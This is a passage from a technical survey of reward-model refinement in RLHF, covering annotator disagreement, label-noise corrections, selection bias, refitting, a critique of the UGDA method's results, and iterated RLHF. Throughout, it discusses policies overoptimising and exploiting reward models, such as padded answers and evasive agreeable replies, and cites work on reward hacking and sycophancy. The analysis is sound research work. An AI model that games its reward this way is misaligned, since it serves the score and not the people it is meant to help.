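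Many close comparisons have no agreed answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair and found conflicting preferences in 39 per cent of pairs in one and 24 per cent in the other. In the samples of these pairs that the researchers read, differences over length contributed to 38 and 44 per cent of the disagreements, unclear prompts to 20 and 22 per cent, and factual errors and other defects in the responses to 14 and 24 per cent. Annotators also disagreed about when and how a model should refuse.

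Reward models often fail to reflect this disagreement. When the researchers trained one on average ratings, it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart where annotators agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points apart where they strongly disagreed. If annotators split evenly over whether a long answer is better, a single label will push the reward model towards one side's preference.

Corrections for label noise usually assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. If ε is the error rate, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected DPO loss, whose form also suits a reward model:

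( (1 − ε) · loss(recorded label) − ε · loss(opposite label) ) / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the loss on correct labels. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement, so an error rate measured on random pairs will underestimate the rate in a selected batch. If the error rate is 10 per cent on random pairs and 30 per cent on selected ones, the formula for the value of noisy labels gives 0.64 and 0.16, so a selected pair would have to be four times as informative to match a random one.

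Experiments confirm that training on difficult pairs can do harm. In simulations for *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the learned reward got worse as more of the training pairs had true win probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in DPO in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They ranked pairs by their loss under models trained on other parts of the data, and policies trained without the hardest pairs did better.

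Flipping the labels of the hardest 40 per cent of pairs did not help, so wrong labels were not the main cause. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. The best share of the data to train on was 64 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model. A small reward model may likewise gain little from pairs that a larger one could learn from, though the study did not train separate reward models.

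### Telling noise from ignorance with repeated labels

Suppose the models in an ensemble disagree about a pair of responses, and one annotator prefers response A. The label could reflect a clear difference that the reward model had missed, or one person's taste. If four more annotators also choose A, a clear difference is much more likely, because all five would agree only one time in 16 if opinion were evenly divided. A vote of three to two suggests that people disagree about the pair, and more labels will not change that.

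Labelling every pair five times would use up the budget quickly. A team can instead have two people independently label a random part of each batch. If each label is wrong with probability ε, the two agree with probability

a = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Rearranging gives 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε)², which is the value of a noisy label relative to a correct one. A label is therefore worth 0.64 of a correct one when agreement is 82 per cent, and 0.16 when agreement is 58 per cent. The calculation treats all disagreement as error, but it shows when a selection rule is choosing pairs that people cannot agree on. Influence scores can then help to find individual labels worth rechecking.

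For contested pairs, the vote share is a better training target than the majority's choice. If a share q of annotators prefers A, the loss becomes

−q log σ(lead of A) − (1 − q) log σ(−lead of A)

and is lowest when the predicted chance of A winning equals q. A vote of three to two then sets a target lead of 0.41. With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows without limit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses such vote shares and also trains a reward model to predict how widely opinions of a response vary.

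### Selection bias and its remedies

A reward model fitted only to selected pairs can become less accurate on ordinary ones. For instance, if most of the selected pairs contain a padded answer, labellers may prefer the shorter response in 70 per cent of them, even if they more often prefer the longer one among the policy's ordinary responses. A model that learns to favour shorter responses will then rank many ordinary pairs wrongly.

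Reweighting corrects this by multiplying each pair's loss by how common that kind of pair is in the policy's outputs, divided by how common it is in the batch. If difficult pairs make up 10 per cent of the outputs and 50 per cent of the batch, each gets a weight of 0.2 and each easy pair gets 1.8. Beygelzimer (2008) used such weights in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* to train classifiers on examples selected for labelling. Ackermann and colleagues use weights to correct for changes in the policy rather than for how the team chose the pairs.

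Weights cannot correct for pairs that had no chance of being selected, so a rule that always takes the top-scoring pairs needs some randomness. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) suggests choosing at random with a small probability and following the rule otherwise. It also derives weights for choosing without replacement from a fixed pool. These weights made linear regression models more accurate. In neural network image classifiers, they removed the bias in the estimated loss but left test results the same or slightly worse.

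The researchers explain that a flexible network fits its training data too closely, which makes its loss look too low, while difficult samples make the loss look too high. These errors partly cancel, and reweighting removes only the error from difficult samples. By this reasoning, reweighting is more likely to help when only a linear head is trained on a frozen network than when every layer of the reward model is trained.

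Adding random on-policy pairs to the batch is simpler and keeps some ordinary cases in the training data, but the direct evidence for it is weak. Gao, Li and colleagues mixed random pairs into batches otherwise sorted from easy to hard, and this did not prevent the decline in DPO. However, they were testing the order of training, and the difficult pairs stayed in the data. Random pairs also let the team estimate the noise rate and compare selection with random choice.

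Replaying old data, or training on earlier pairs together with the new ones, protects what the reward model has already learned. But 500 new pairs added to 50,000 old ones make up only 1 per cent of the data and may have little effect. Including each new pair four times raises their share to nearly 4 per cent. *RLTHF* found that four copies worked better than one or eight, and warns that too many distort the data and cause overfitting. None of these studies compares refitting the reward model with and without old data.

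### Refitting from scratch or updating the weights

Refitting the reward model from scratch means starting again from the pretrained network and training on all the labels worth keeping. The result does not depend on the order in which the labels arrived, and mistakes from an earlier refit carry over only if the labels that caused them are still in the data. Updating the existing weights takes less compute and can happen during reinforcement learning, but the reward model may forget old distinctions or overfit a small batch.

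Training a new reward model each round and updating an existing one have both worked. *RLTHF* trained a new one each round, while *Cooper* and the system of Asghari and colleagues kept updating theirs during reinforcement learning. Wu and Choudhury continuously adapted a reward model to unlabelled responses during PPO, and the policy learned faster and generalised better than with a fixed reward model. None of these experiments compares the two approaches on the same labels. For a team that refits only a few times, training from scratch is the safer choice, since it takes modest compute and the procedure already includes the old data.

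Refitting can also change the scale of the rewards. If the new model's differences in reward between responses are twice as large, the same KL penalty is half as strong relative to them, and the policy will move further from its reference. Scoring a fixed set of responses with both models shows the change, and dividing the new scores by a constant corrects it. PPO's value function, the network that predicts future reward, also depends on the old scores. Ackermann and colleagues reset it after each refit. Resetting it without changing the reward model had almost no effect, with a win rate of 60.0 per cent against 59.6 for standard training.

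### Checks before using the new reward model

The most important check is accuracy on a random sample of the current policy's pairs that the team held out of training. The old and new reward models should rank the same pairs. If, out of 400 pairs, the new model correctly ranks 50 that the old model got wrong and misranks 30 that the old model got right, accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Testing the two models on separate samples of 400 would give a standard error of about 3 points.

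Selected pairs are a poor substitute for a random sample when measuring the reward model's accuracy. If the model ranks 60 per cent of difficult pairs and 90 per cent of easy ones correctly, its accuracy is 75 per cent on a batch that is half difficult, but 87 per cent on outputs that are one-tenth difficult. If the team knows each pair's chance of selection, and the model has not been trained on the pairs, the team can correct the estimate by weighting them. Farquhar and colleagues recommend this for evaluation even where weighting does not help training.

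The original test set shows whether refitting has made the model worse at what it had already learned. A small gain on it is weak evidence of how the model will behave in training, but a clear drop is a reason to refit again with more old data or fewer copies of the new pairs.

If a language model supplied some of the training labels, the test set must have fresh human labels, because a test set labelled by the same model would repeat its biases. The annotators should not see any model's label before giving their own. The reward model's accuracy should be compared with how often the annotators agree with one another, not with 100 per cent. The team should also have people judge a separate sample of the new model's highest-scoring responses, because a random sample may miss a rare exploit.

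## A complete procedure that combines uncertainty and influence

Uncertainty-Gradient based Data Augmentation (UGDA) combines the steps described so far. It selects rollouts by uncertainty and influence, labels them, refits the reward model and trains the policy again. *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that UGDA produced better policies than every baseline it tested. However, the paper's appendix shows that the results depend heavily on two thresholds, and the paper does not measure overoptimisation directly.

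### The steps in order

1. Train three reward models on human preference pairs, as LoRA adapters on one shared network.
2. Train a policy with PPO on the average of their rewards, minus the usual KL penalty.
3. Save every rollout from that training run.
4. Compute the variance of the three rewards for each rollout, and keep the half with the highest variance.
5. Compute the influence of each remaining rollout on a validation set, and keep the half with the highest influence.
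6. Have GPT-4 or people score these rollouts from 1 to 5.
7. Convert each score into a target reward for each ensemble member, and refit the members to the targets by squared error.
8. Train the policy again on the average of the refitted members.

A quarter of all rollouts therefore need a label. Sun and colleagues do not report how many rollouts they collected. If a run produced 100,000, GPT-4 would have to score 25,000, which is more than most teams could have people label. The influence filter would need gradients for 50,000 rollouts. At the speed Xia and colleagues reported for a 7-billion-parameter model, computing them would take about nine hours on one GPU.

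The paper describes the last step both as further fine-tuning and as training a new policy, so it is also unclear whether this step starts from the first policy. If it does, part of any improvement could come from the extra training.

### Eight rollouts, two labels

The rollouts in this table are invented. The table shows influence as an average cosine with the validation gradient, separately for a helpfulness validation set and a harmlessness validation set.

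| Rollout | Rewards from the three members | Variance | Influence, helpful | Influence, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Short correct answer | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.01 | | |
| B. Padded answer with many headings | 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 | 0.03 | | |
| C. Polite refusal | 0.2, 1.4, 0.8 | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| D. Teasing joke about a friend | −0.5, 1.0, 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| E. Off-topic list | −1.3, −1.1, −0.6 | 0.09 | | |
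| F. Medical advice with warnings | 0.1, 1.6, 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| G. Answer that stops halfway | −0.9, 0.0, −0.3 | 0.14 | | |
| H. Text that mixes two languages | −1.5, 0.3, −0.6 | 0.54 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The variance filter keeps C, D, F and H. Rollout H has the highest variance, but the influence filter removes it because its gradient has almost nothing in common with the validation gradients. Sun and colleagues added the influence filter because they observed that not every uncertain rollout helps refine the reward model.

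Which two rollouts remain depends on how the two influence scores are combined. The paper's formula takes the higher score, which selects C (0.10) and F (0.08). According to the description of the experiments, however, the researchers took the mean, which selects F (0.06) and D (0.05). The maximum favours rollouts, such as refusals, that matter for one task, while the mean favours rollouts that help a little with both.

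Rollout B shows a weakness of the variance filter. It has the highest average reward of the eight, so PPO will reinforce it the most, but all three members overrate it and the filter discards it. The filter also uses the variance of a single response's score, which can reflect arbitrary constants instead of real disagreement about which response is better. With only three members, this variance is a rough estimate. Its typical relative error is 100 per cent by the formula that Hahami and colleagues use.

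### Turning a score into a reward

UGDA converts each score to the ensemble members' own reward scales. For a rollout with score j, the target for ensemble member i is

target = (the reward that 20j per cent of member i's rewards do not exceed) + ε

where ε is a small random number. Suppose that the rewards member 1 gave during training have these quantiles:

| Score | Percentile | Target for member 1 |
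|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20th | −1.0 |
| 2 | 40th | −0.3 |
| 3 | 60th | 0.4 |
| 4 | 80th | 1.1 |
| 5 | 100th | 2.6 |

If GPT-4 rates the medical advice in rollout F as 4, member 1's target is 1.1. Its current reward is 0.1, so the squared error is 1.0 and training raises the reward. Members 2 and 3 have their own quantiles, so if their 80th percentiles are 1.2 and 1.0, training lowers their rewards from 1.6 and 1.3 towards those values. Once all three members reach their targets, the variance of their rewards for this rollout falls from 0.42 to 0.01.

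A score of 5 maps to the highest reward that the member has given. After overoptimisation, that reward may well belong to an exploit. The refit can then raise an excellent answer to the level of the exploit but not above it, and the exploit keeps its high reward unless somebody labels it or a similar response. The maximum also depends on a single rollout, so one outlier with a reward of 9 would make 9 the target for every response with a score of 5. GPT-4 gave that score to 16 per cent of the responses it scored.

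At the other end, a score of 1 maps to the 20th percentile. If member 1 had correctly given a harmful response a reward of −1.5, the target would be −1.0, so training would raise the reward. Using the middle of each fifth (the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles) would reduce both problems.

The formula also takes its quantiles from rewards after the KL penalty, while the refitted model predicts the reward before the penalty. The targets are therefore somewhat too low, and PPO then subtracts the penalty again. The effect is small if the penalty is small compared with the differences between rewards. A larger risk is that the refitting loss uses only the relabelled rollouts, with no term for the original preference pairs and no weights to correct for selection bias.

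### What the influence filter favours

UGDA takes its influence formula from *LESS*, including the correction for Adam, the random projection and the cosine similarity. Sun and colleagues describe the result as influence on policy optimisation but do not state which loss they use to compute the gradients. Each validation sample is a prompt with one preferred response, and a Bradley-Terry loss needs two responses, so they most likely used the same loss as *LESS*, which measures how improbable a given text is under the policy.

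That choice would make it possible to score unlabelled samples, because the loss on a text does not depend on its reward. But the score would then estimate whether imitating a rollout makes the preferred responses in the validation set more probable, rather than how much a label for that rollout would improve the reward model.

The difference matters most for exploits. A rollout stuffed with headings or apologies pulls the policy away from the responses people preferred, so its influence would probably be low and the influence filter would remove it. But the reward model needs to train on a low score for that rollout. The variance filter could also remove it, because all ensemble members score it highly. Nobody has published a check of which rollouts UGDA discards.

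### Reported results

The experiments used Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The policy was Gemma with 7 billion parameters, and the reward models had 2 or 7 billion. The gold reward model was a Llama 2 reward model with 13 billion parameters. Unlike the gold model of Gao and colleagues, it did not label the original training pairs, so its scores are a separate estimate of quality, not the target that the smaller models were trained to match.

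The baselines included PPO and two methods that lower the reward when the ensemble disagrees: the lower confidence bound, which subtracts a measure of uncertainty from the average reward, and the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues. The most important baseline retrained the LoRA reward models on a random quarter of the rollouts with GPT-4's scores. The table gives average gold reward.

| Method | 2B, helpful | 2B, harmless | 7B, helpful | 7B, harmless |
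|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| PPO, no new labels | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| PPO, random quarter labelled | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Lower confidence bound, no new labels | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Variance penalty, no new labels | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Retraining baseline, random quarter labelled | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| UGDA, selected quarter labelled | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

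UGDA scored 0.12 to 0.19 higher than the retraining baseline. That lead is about a third to a half of the standard deviation of gold scores across individual responses from the SFT model, which is about 0.4. UGDA's smallest lead over any method was 0.08, on harmlessness with the larger reward model, where the variance penalty reached 0.80 without any new labels.

Random labels brought little benefit to the other baselines. Sun and colleagues also gave a randomly chosen quarter, labelled by GPT-4, to PPO and to both methods that penalise disagreement. Across the two reward models and two tests, gold reward rose in five of the twelve comparisons, fell in six and stayed the same in one. So either labels are much more useful when the samples are selected by UGDA than when they are chosen at random, or the refit differs in some other way between UGDA and these baselines.

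The refitted reward models also ranked human preference pairs more accurately. The figures are percentages.

| Reward model | 2B, helpful | 2B, harmless | 7B, helpful | 7B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 62.3 | 62.7 | 65.2 | 64.8 |
| Retraining baseline | 66.4 | 66.1 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| UGDA | 69.3 | 68.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 |

These gains of 2 to 3 points over the retraining baseline were measured on pairs in the original dataset. UGDA is meant to keep the reward model accurate on the policy's own responses, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for those. On RewardBench, UGDA's reward model beat the baselines on chat and safety but not on reasoning, perhaps because few of the selected rollouts involved reasoning.

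On three general benchmarks with the 2B reward model, UGDA again came first, but by smaller margins. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 14.2 per cent, against 13.1 for the retraining baseline and 11.7 for PPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 13.6, followed by the variance penalty at 12.9. On MT-Bench-101, which tests longer conversations, it scored 6.1 against 5.5 for the runner-up. A win rate near 14 per cent on AlpacaEval has a standard error of about 1 point, so UGDA's 1.1-point lead could be due to chance.

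When GPT-4 compared responses from UGDA and the retraining baseline, it preferred UGDA's in 49 to 55 per cent of cases and the baseline's in 22 to 33 per cent, depending on how far the influence step compressed the gradients.

The ablation compared four ways of choosing the rollouts to label: at random, by variance alone, by influence alone, and by both. Sun and colleagues report that dropping either filter hurt performance. They show the results only in a bar chart, without numbers or error bars, and do not say whether each version labelled the same number of rollouts. At the default threshold, filtering by variance alone would keep half the rollouts, compared with a quarter when using both filters.

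### The test with flipped labels

The researchers also trained the first ensemble on preference data with 20 per cent of the labels flipped. UGDA still had the highest gold reward. With the 2B reward model, it scored 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.73 for harmlessness, while the retraining baseline scored 0.57 on both. With the 7B model, UGDA scored 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.83 for harmlessness, compared with 0.67 and 0.72 for the baseline.

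Flipping labels lowered the scores of UGDA and the retraining baseline by about the same amount, 0.07 averaged over the four settings, although Sun and colleagues conclude that UGDA suffers less from noise on most measures. The variance penalty's helpfulness score with the 2B model rose from 0.56 to 0.60 when labels were flipped, which suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance.

The GPT-4 comparison for this test is hard to trust because three of its four sets of win, tie and loss percentages match, to the first decimal place, sets from the experiment with clean labels. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and a plotting mistake would explain it. Until someone repeats the comparison, it is not good evidence for the paper's claim that UGDA did even better with noisy labels.

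### Sensitivity to the thresholds

Both filters have a default threshold of 0.5, so each removes the lower half. The appendix gives the gold reward for all nine combinations of the thresholds 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The table uses results with gradients compressed to 8,192 numbers.

| Setting | Retraining baseline | UGDA, main result | Default thresholds in the appendix | Range over nine combinations |
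|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, helpful | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| 2B, harmless | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.31 to 0.89 |
| 7B, helpful | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.47 to 0.87 |
| 7B, harmless | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.48 to 1.11 |

The default thresholds always gave a lower result in the appendix than in the main experiment, as did compressing the gradients to 4,096 numbers. For harmlessness with the 2B model, the difference is 0.14, which is most of UGDA's lead of 0.19.

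One possible explanation is that the appendix describes runs with the noisier flipped-label data, since it refers to the measures in the table for flipped labels. UGDA would then still beat the retraining baseline in every setting, though by only 0.02 in one. But only one of the four default results in the table above matches the flipped-label test, so some of the variation would remain unexplained. The paper reports no repeated runs from which to estimate this variation.

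Neighbouring settings can also produce very different gold rewards. In the row with the widest relative spread, moving one threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 raised gold reward from 0.31 to 0.75. A team would need its own gold reward model to choose thresholds from results like these.

The best evidence in the paper that selection helps is that gold reward rose, on average, as the thresholds became stricter. With both thresholds at 0.3, UGDA labels 49 per cent of the rollouts, and gold reward averaged 0.51 across the eight combinations of reward model, test and compression level. At the default thresholds, it labels 25 per cent, and gold reward averaged 0.73. With both at 0.7, it labels 9 per cent, and gold reward averaged 0.83. The strictest setting beat the loosest in all eight combinations.

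The same pattern suggests a fault in the refit. The SFT model averaged 0.60, so labelling half the rollouts produced a worse policy than no reinforcement learning, which should not happen with good labels. One possible cause is the conversion into only five reward levels. Where the ensemble already ranked responses well, replacing its finer distinctions with five coarse targets could make the reward model worse. Stricter thresholds would limit the damage because fewer rollouts would be labelled.

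### Overlap between selection, labelling and testing

The influence filter used the prompts and preferred responses from the helpfulness and harmlessness test sets, and the researchers then measured performance on the same two sets. UGDA never trains on those responses, but it picks rollouts that resemble them, which gives it an advantage over the baselines that choose rollouts at random. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias avoided this problem in their pruning experiment by testing only on pairs they had not used to compute influence. Min and colleagues found that the choice of validation set can reverse an influence ranking, so the overlap may matter more than one would expect from such indirect use of the test data.

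GPT-4 scored the rollouts used to refit the reward model and also judged the final responses, with instructions that stressed correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness both times. If GPT-4 favours a certain tone, UGDA can teach the policy that tone and then be rated higher because of it. The gold reward model and the human preference pairs do not have this problem, so they are better evidence than the GPT-4 comparisons.

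Sun and colleagues justify using GPT-4 by comparing its scores with people's. The two matched on 84 to 90 per cent of rollouts, depending on the score. This is remarkably high for a five-point scale, since annotators often disagree even about which of two responses is better. The paper does not report how many people took part, how many rollouts they scored or whether they saw GPT-4's answers.

### Whether it reduces overoptimisation

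The paper reports results only from the end of each run, with no curve of gold reward against KL divergence or training steps. A higher final score could mean that gold reward peaked later, or that it rose faster and then fell just as sharply.

With the 2B reward model, the PPO baseline ended at 0.62 on helpfulness, the same score as the SFT model it started from. The policy may have barely moved, leaving no overoptimisation for UGDA to fix, or it may have improved and then lost all its gains to overoptimisation. Measuring gold reward at a few saved checkpoints would have shown which happened.

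In the appendix's example conversation, a user asks what black culture is, and none of the five trained policies describes it. UGDA's replies are the longest with either reward model and consist of statements about equality and respect. Sun and colleagues present them as more comprehensive and helpful. A single conversation proves little, but a policy that exploits its reward model might also produce long, agreeable replies that avoid the question.

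The researchers ran only one round of refinement, so the experiment cannot show whether the policy would find new exploits in the refitted reward model. They do not list this among their limitations. The limitations they list are that they did not study newer methods such as DPO, that limited computing resources kept them to one dataset and two tests, that their analysis of the thresholds was restricted, and that results that rely on GPT-4 as a judge may be hard to reproduce.

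### Replications and later methods

No independent replication of UGDA appears to have been published. *RewardUQ* lists it among the methods that use LoRA ensembles to filter uncertain samples but does not test it. The paper also notes that most such work adopts one uncertainty estimator without comparing it with others. The method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, unlike UGDA, uses no new labels. It updates only a small part of the reward model, on the grounds that full retraining in every iteration takes too much compute.

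The closest successor keeps the uncertainty filter and drops influence. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, let the current policy write 20 responses to each prompt, and each ensemble member votes for its favourite. If p_j is the share of votes for response j, the disagreement is

vote entropy = −Σ p_j log p_j

The entropy of the votes is zero when all members agree and 0.67 when five members split three to two. Arbitrary constants do not affect the votes, which fixes the problem with UGDA's variance. *AERO* sets a threshold for each batch at the point that best separates high entropies from low ones, instead of using a fixed half. If five prompts have entropies of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, only the last two get new labels.

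*AERO* also excludes pairs for which the ensemble members, on average, give each response close to a 50% chance of being preferred. For prompts with low disagreement, the ensemble supplies the labels. These labels are used to train the policy but never the reward model, so the ensemble is not trained on its own predictions.

With policies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, *AERO* reached higher win rates than three other online methods for the same number of requested labels, over three runs each. Its lead over the best of them was small but consistent on the Llama policy. *AERO* also trains on pairs labelled by its ensemble, which the comparison doesn't count, so some of the advantage may come from additional training data. The reward model that supplied the requested labels also measured the win rates.

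Zhang and colleagues, whose method combines uncertainty with reachability, offer a better-founded way to join the two criteria than filtering twice. For a linear reward model, they derive exactly how much one label reduces the average squared uncertainty over the situations that matter:

reduction = zᵀH⁻¹ΣH⁻¹z / (1 + zᵀH⁻¹z)

Here z holds the candidate's features, H summarises the labelled samples as in the Bayesian last layer, and Σ summarises the features of the situations that matter. Suppose H is the identity matrix and two candidates each have a single, different feature with a value of 1. Both have an uncertainty of 1. If Σ has 0.9 on the diagonal for the first candidate's feature and 0.1 for the second's, the reductions are 0.45 and 0.05. UGDA filters by variance before it computes influence, so its filter would rank the two equally and would discard a highly relevant rollout whose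 variance fell just below the median.

The strongest support for UGDA's basic idea of labelling an optimised policy's outputs comes from *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026), which uses neither filter. Before the final round of training, its method samples outputs to label from a policy optimised against the current reward, giving extra weight to the less probable ones. In tests on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the reward with these labels reduced reward hacking, which persisted when the labels were for the starting model's outputs instead.

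The paper analyses a simple case with one good output and K bad ones that the reward model overrates. The starting model produces a bad output with probability ε, and each label corrects the score of only the labelled output. With K = 100 and ε = 0.001, after 71,000 labels on the starting model's outputs, at least a tenth of the final policy's outputs would still be bad with 95 per cent probability. About 1,500 labels chosen by the paper's method are enough to correct the scores of all the bad outputs with the same probability. A real reward model generalises from one label to similar responses, so the gap should be smaller in practice.

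This method selects outputs by their probability under the optimised policy, whether or not an ensemble disagrees about them. It can therefore select a response like the padded answer in rollout B, which UGDA's variance filter discards.

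## Repeating the loop and what happens to overoptimisation

A reward model is refitted on one policy's responses, but training a new policy against it changes the responses again. Developers therefore repeat the cycle of labelling, refitting and policy training, as Anthropic and Meta did for their early chat models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured gold reward over four such rounds. Overoptimisation tended to shrink with each round but never disappeared, and the results depended heavily on what each round kept from earlier ones.

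### What each round keeps

Every round follows the same steps.

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each prompt.
2. Annotators mark the better response.
3. The team combines the new pairs with pairs from earlier rounds.
4. It trains a new reward model on the combined pairs, always starting from the same checkpoint.
5. It uses this reward model alone or combines it with those from earlier rounds.
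6. It picks a starting point for the policy and trains it with PPO.

Three of these steps involve a choice.

| Choice | Options that Wolf and colleagues tested |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only; all rounds pooled; an equal share from each round, with the total size fixed |
| Reward | Newest reward model; average score of all reward models so far; lowest score; one model with averaged parameters |
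| Starting policy | SFT model; latest policy; a point between the last round's start and finish |

The in-between starting point is an average of parameters:

start of round k = (1 − η) · start of round k−1 + η · end of round k−1

With η = 1, the policy simply continues from where it stopped. Smaller values undo part of the last round's training.

Wolf and colleagues used prompts from AlpacaFarm, a policy with 410 million parameters, and reward models with 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. Each round added labels for 1,000 prompts and trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. The KL penalty was only 0.0001, so the policies could move far enough to show overoptimisation. The researchers scored responses to 2,000 unseen prompts every 300 steps, and ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. Four rounds took about 35 hours on one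 A100 GPU, plus 18 hours for gold scoring.

### Four rounds of gold reward

In the first round, gold reward collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model exceeded about 200 nats, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model kept a positive gold reward even at high KL. With pooled data, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed in every round, and the policy earned more gold reward at the same KL. For most methods, gains became small after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained in every configuration after the fourth round.

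The first reward model was probably very weak, because it learned from 1,000 pairs and Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The later improvement could therefore come from more data rather than newer data. However, in the runs that used only the newest round, each reward model also learned from 1,000 pairs, and these runs avoided the collapse too. This suggests that labels on a later policy's responses helped even when the dataset did not grow, although this configuration had only four seeds.

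Pooling all the data gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round. Taking an equal share from each round was only slightly better than using the newest round alone. Since those two datasets were the same size, most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more pairs, not from including data from earlier policies. Including each prompt exactly once in the sampled dataset made little difference.

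### Errors that an average hides

Average scores can conceal the errors that matter most in policy training. If a reward model overrates 2 per cent of responses by 3 points each and scores the rest correctly, its average is too high by only 0.06. PPO will nevertheless push the policy towards that 2 per cent. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of proxy rewards with the distribution of gold rewards. They rescaled both to a mean of zero and a variance of one and computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

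MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are gold rewards, b and b′ are proxy rewards, and k measures how close two numbers are:

k(a, b) = exp( −(a − b)² / (2h²) )

The kernel equals 1 for identical numbers and approaches zero as the difference between them grows, at a rate set by the width h. If the two distributions are the same, the three averages cancel and the MMD is zero.

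Suppose that half the gold rewards are −1 and half are 1, while three-quarters of the proxy rewards are −0.58 and a quarter are 1.73. Both sets have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so neither statistic distinguishes them. With h = 1, however, MMD² is 0.57 + 0.65 − 1.10 = 0.12. The difference arises because the proxy gives very high rewards to a small group of responses, while the gold model gives moderately high rewards to a larger group.

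In all four rounds of the experiment, the MMD fell at first and then rose again at high KL, with the fastest rise in round one. Even in later rounds, when the average scores had moved closer together, the reward model was still inaccurate when the policy was far from the SFT model.

A low MMD does not prove that the reward model ranks responses correctly, because the measure does not depend on which reward belongs to which response. In the example, a proxy that swapped the gold rewards of 1 and −1 would have an MMD of zero but wrongly rank every pair containing one of each. Runs that used only the newest data had a consistently low MMD in the last round but earned less gold reward than runs with pooled data. It therefore makes sense to use the MMD alongside accuracy on individual pairs.

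### Combining reward models from different rounds

With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or weights of models from different rounds worked about as well as using the newest model alone. Unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble, these models are trained on different data. A reward model from the first round was not trained on responses like those of the fourth policy, so including it in an average can bring back errors that later labels had corrected.

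Combining helped more when the reward models had 160 million parameters. Averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to the results of pooling the data. Wolf and colleagues suggest that combination methods need more capable reward models to work well. Taking the lowest score has an intuitive advantage, since an exploit works only if the reward models from every round overrate it. But policy training then requires scores from every reward model, and the arbitrary constants in those scores have to be comparable. Pooling the data requires only one reward model during policy training, although refitting it takes longer each round.

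### Where the policy restarts

Restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. It discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds and passes on improvements only through the reward model. Policies that continued from the previous round kept their faults. After overoptimising again in the second round, they never recovered, and their average gold reward did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy, because a nearly deterministic policy rarely tries alternatives that would score higher.

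Starting each round's policy between the old and new parameters produced steady gains on average, and larger gains with the larger reward model, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. The researchers think this method might eventually match or overtake restarting from the SFT model, because a policy that restarts every round can improve only as much as one round of training allows. They ran only four rounds, which was too few to test this.

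These results seem to conflict with those of Ackermann and colleagues, whose policies kept improving when training continued after each refit of the reward model on reweighted old labels. The results probably differ because Ackermann and colleagues updated the reward model in short stages, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained each policy well past its peak before collecting new labels. It is less risky to continue training a policy that is still improving than one that has collapsed.

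A related choice is the reference policy for the KL penalty. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses a relative of DPO in which each round's best policy has an exact formula. A number α sets how closely the reference follows the current policy, from 0, which keeps the original reference, to 1, which replaces it with the current policy every round.

Suppose two responses, A and B, start out equally probable, and people prefer A 55 per cent of the time. If the update strength is 4, each round adds 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 to the log of the ratio of A's probability to B's, while the reference retains a fraction α of what built up in earlier rounds.

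| Reference policy | Log ratio after many rounds | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (α = 0) | 0.2 | 55% |
| Mostly current (α = 0.9) | 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 | 88% |
| Fully current (α = 1) | Grows by 0.2 per round; 10 after 50 rounds | 99.995% after 50 rounds |

When the reference is always the latest policy, even a slight preference for A over B eventually eliminates B, which leaves annotators almost no variety to compare. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy can instead cycle among the three. Chen and colleagues saw both patterns when they ran the formula on preferences derived from HelpSteer ratings, with four responses per prompt, but they did not train a language model.

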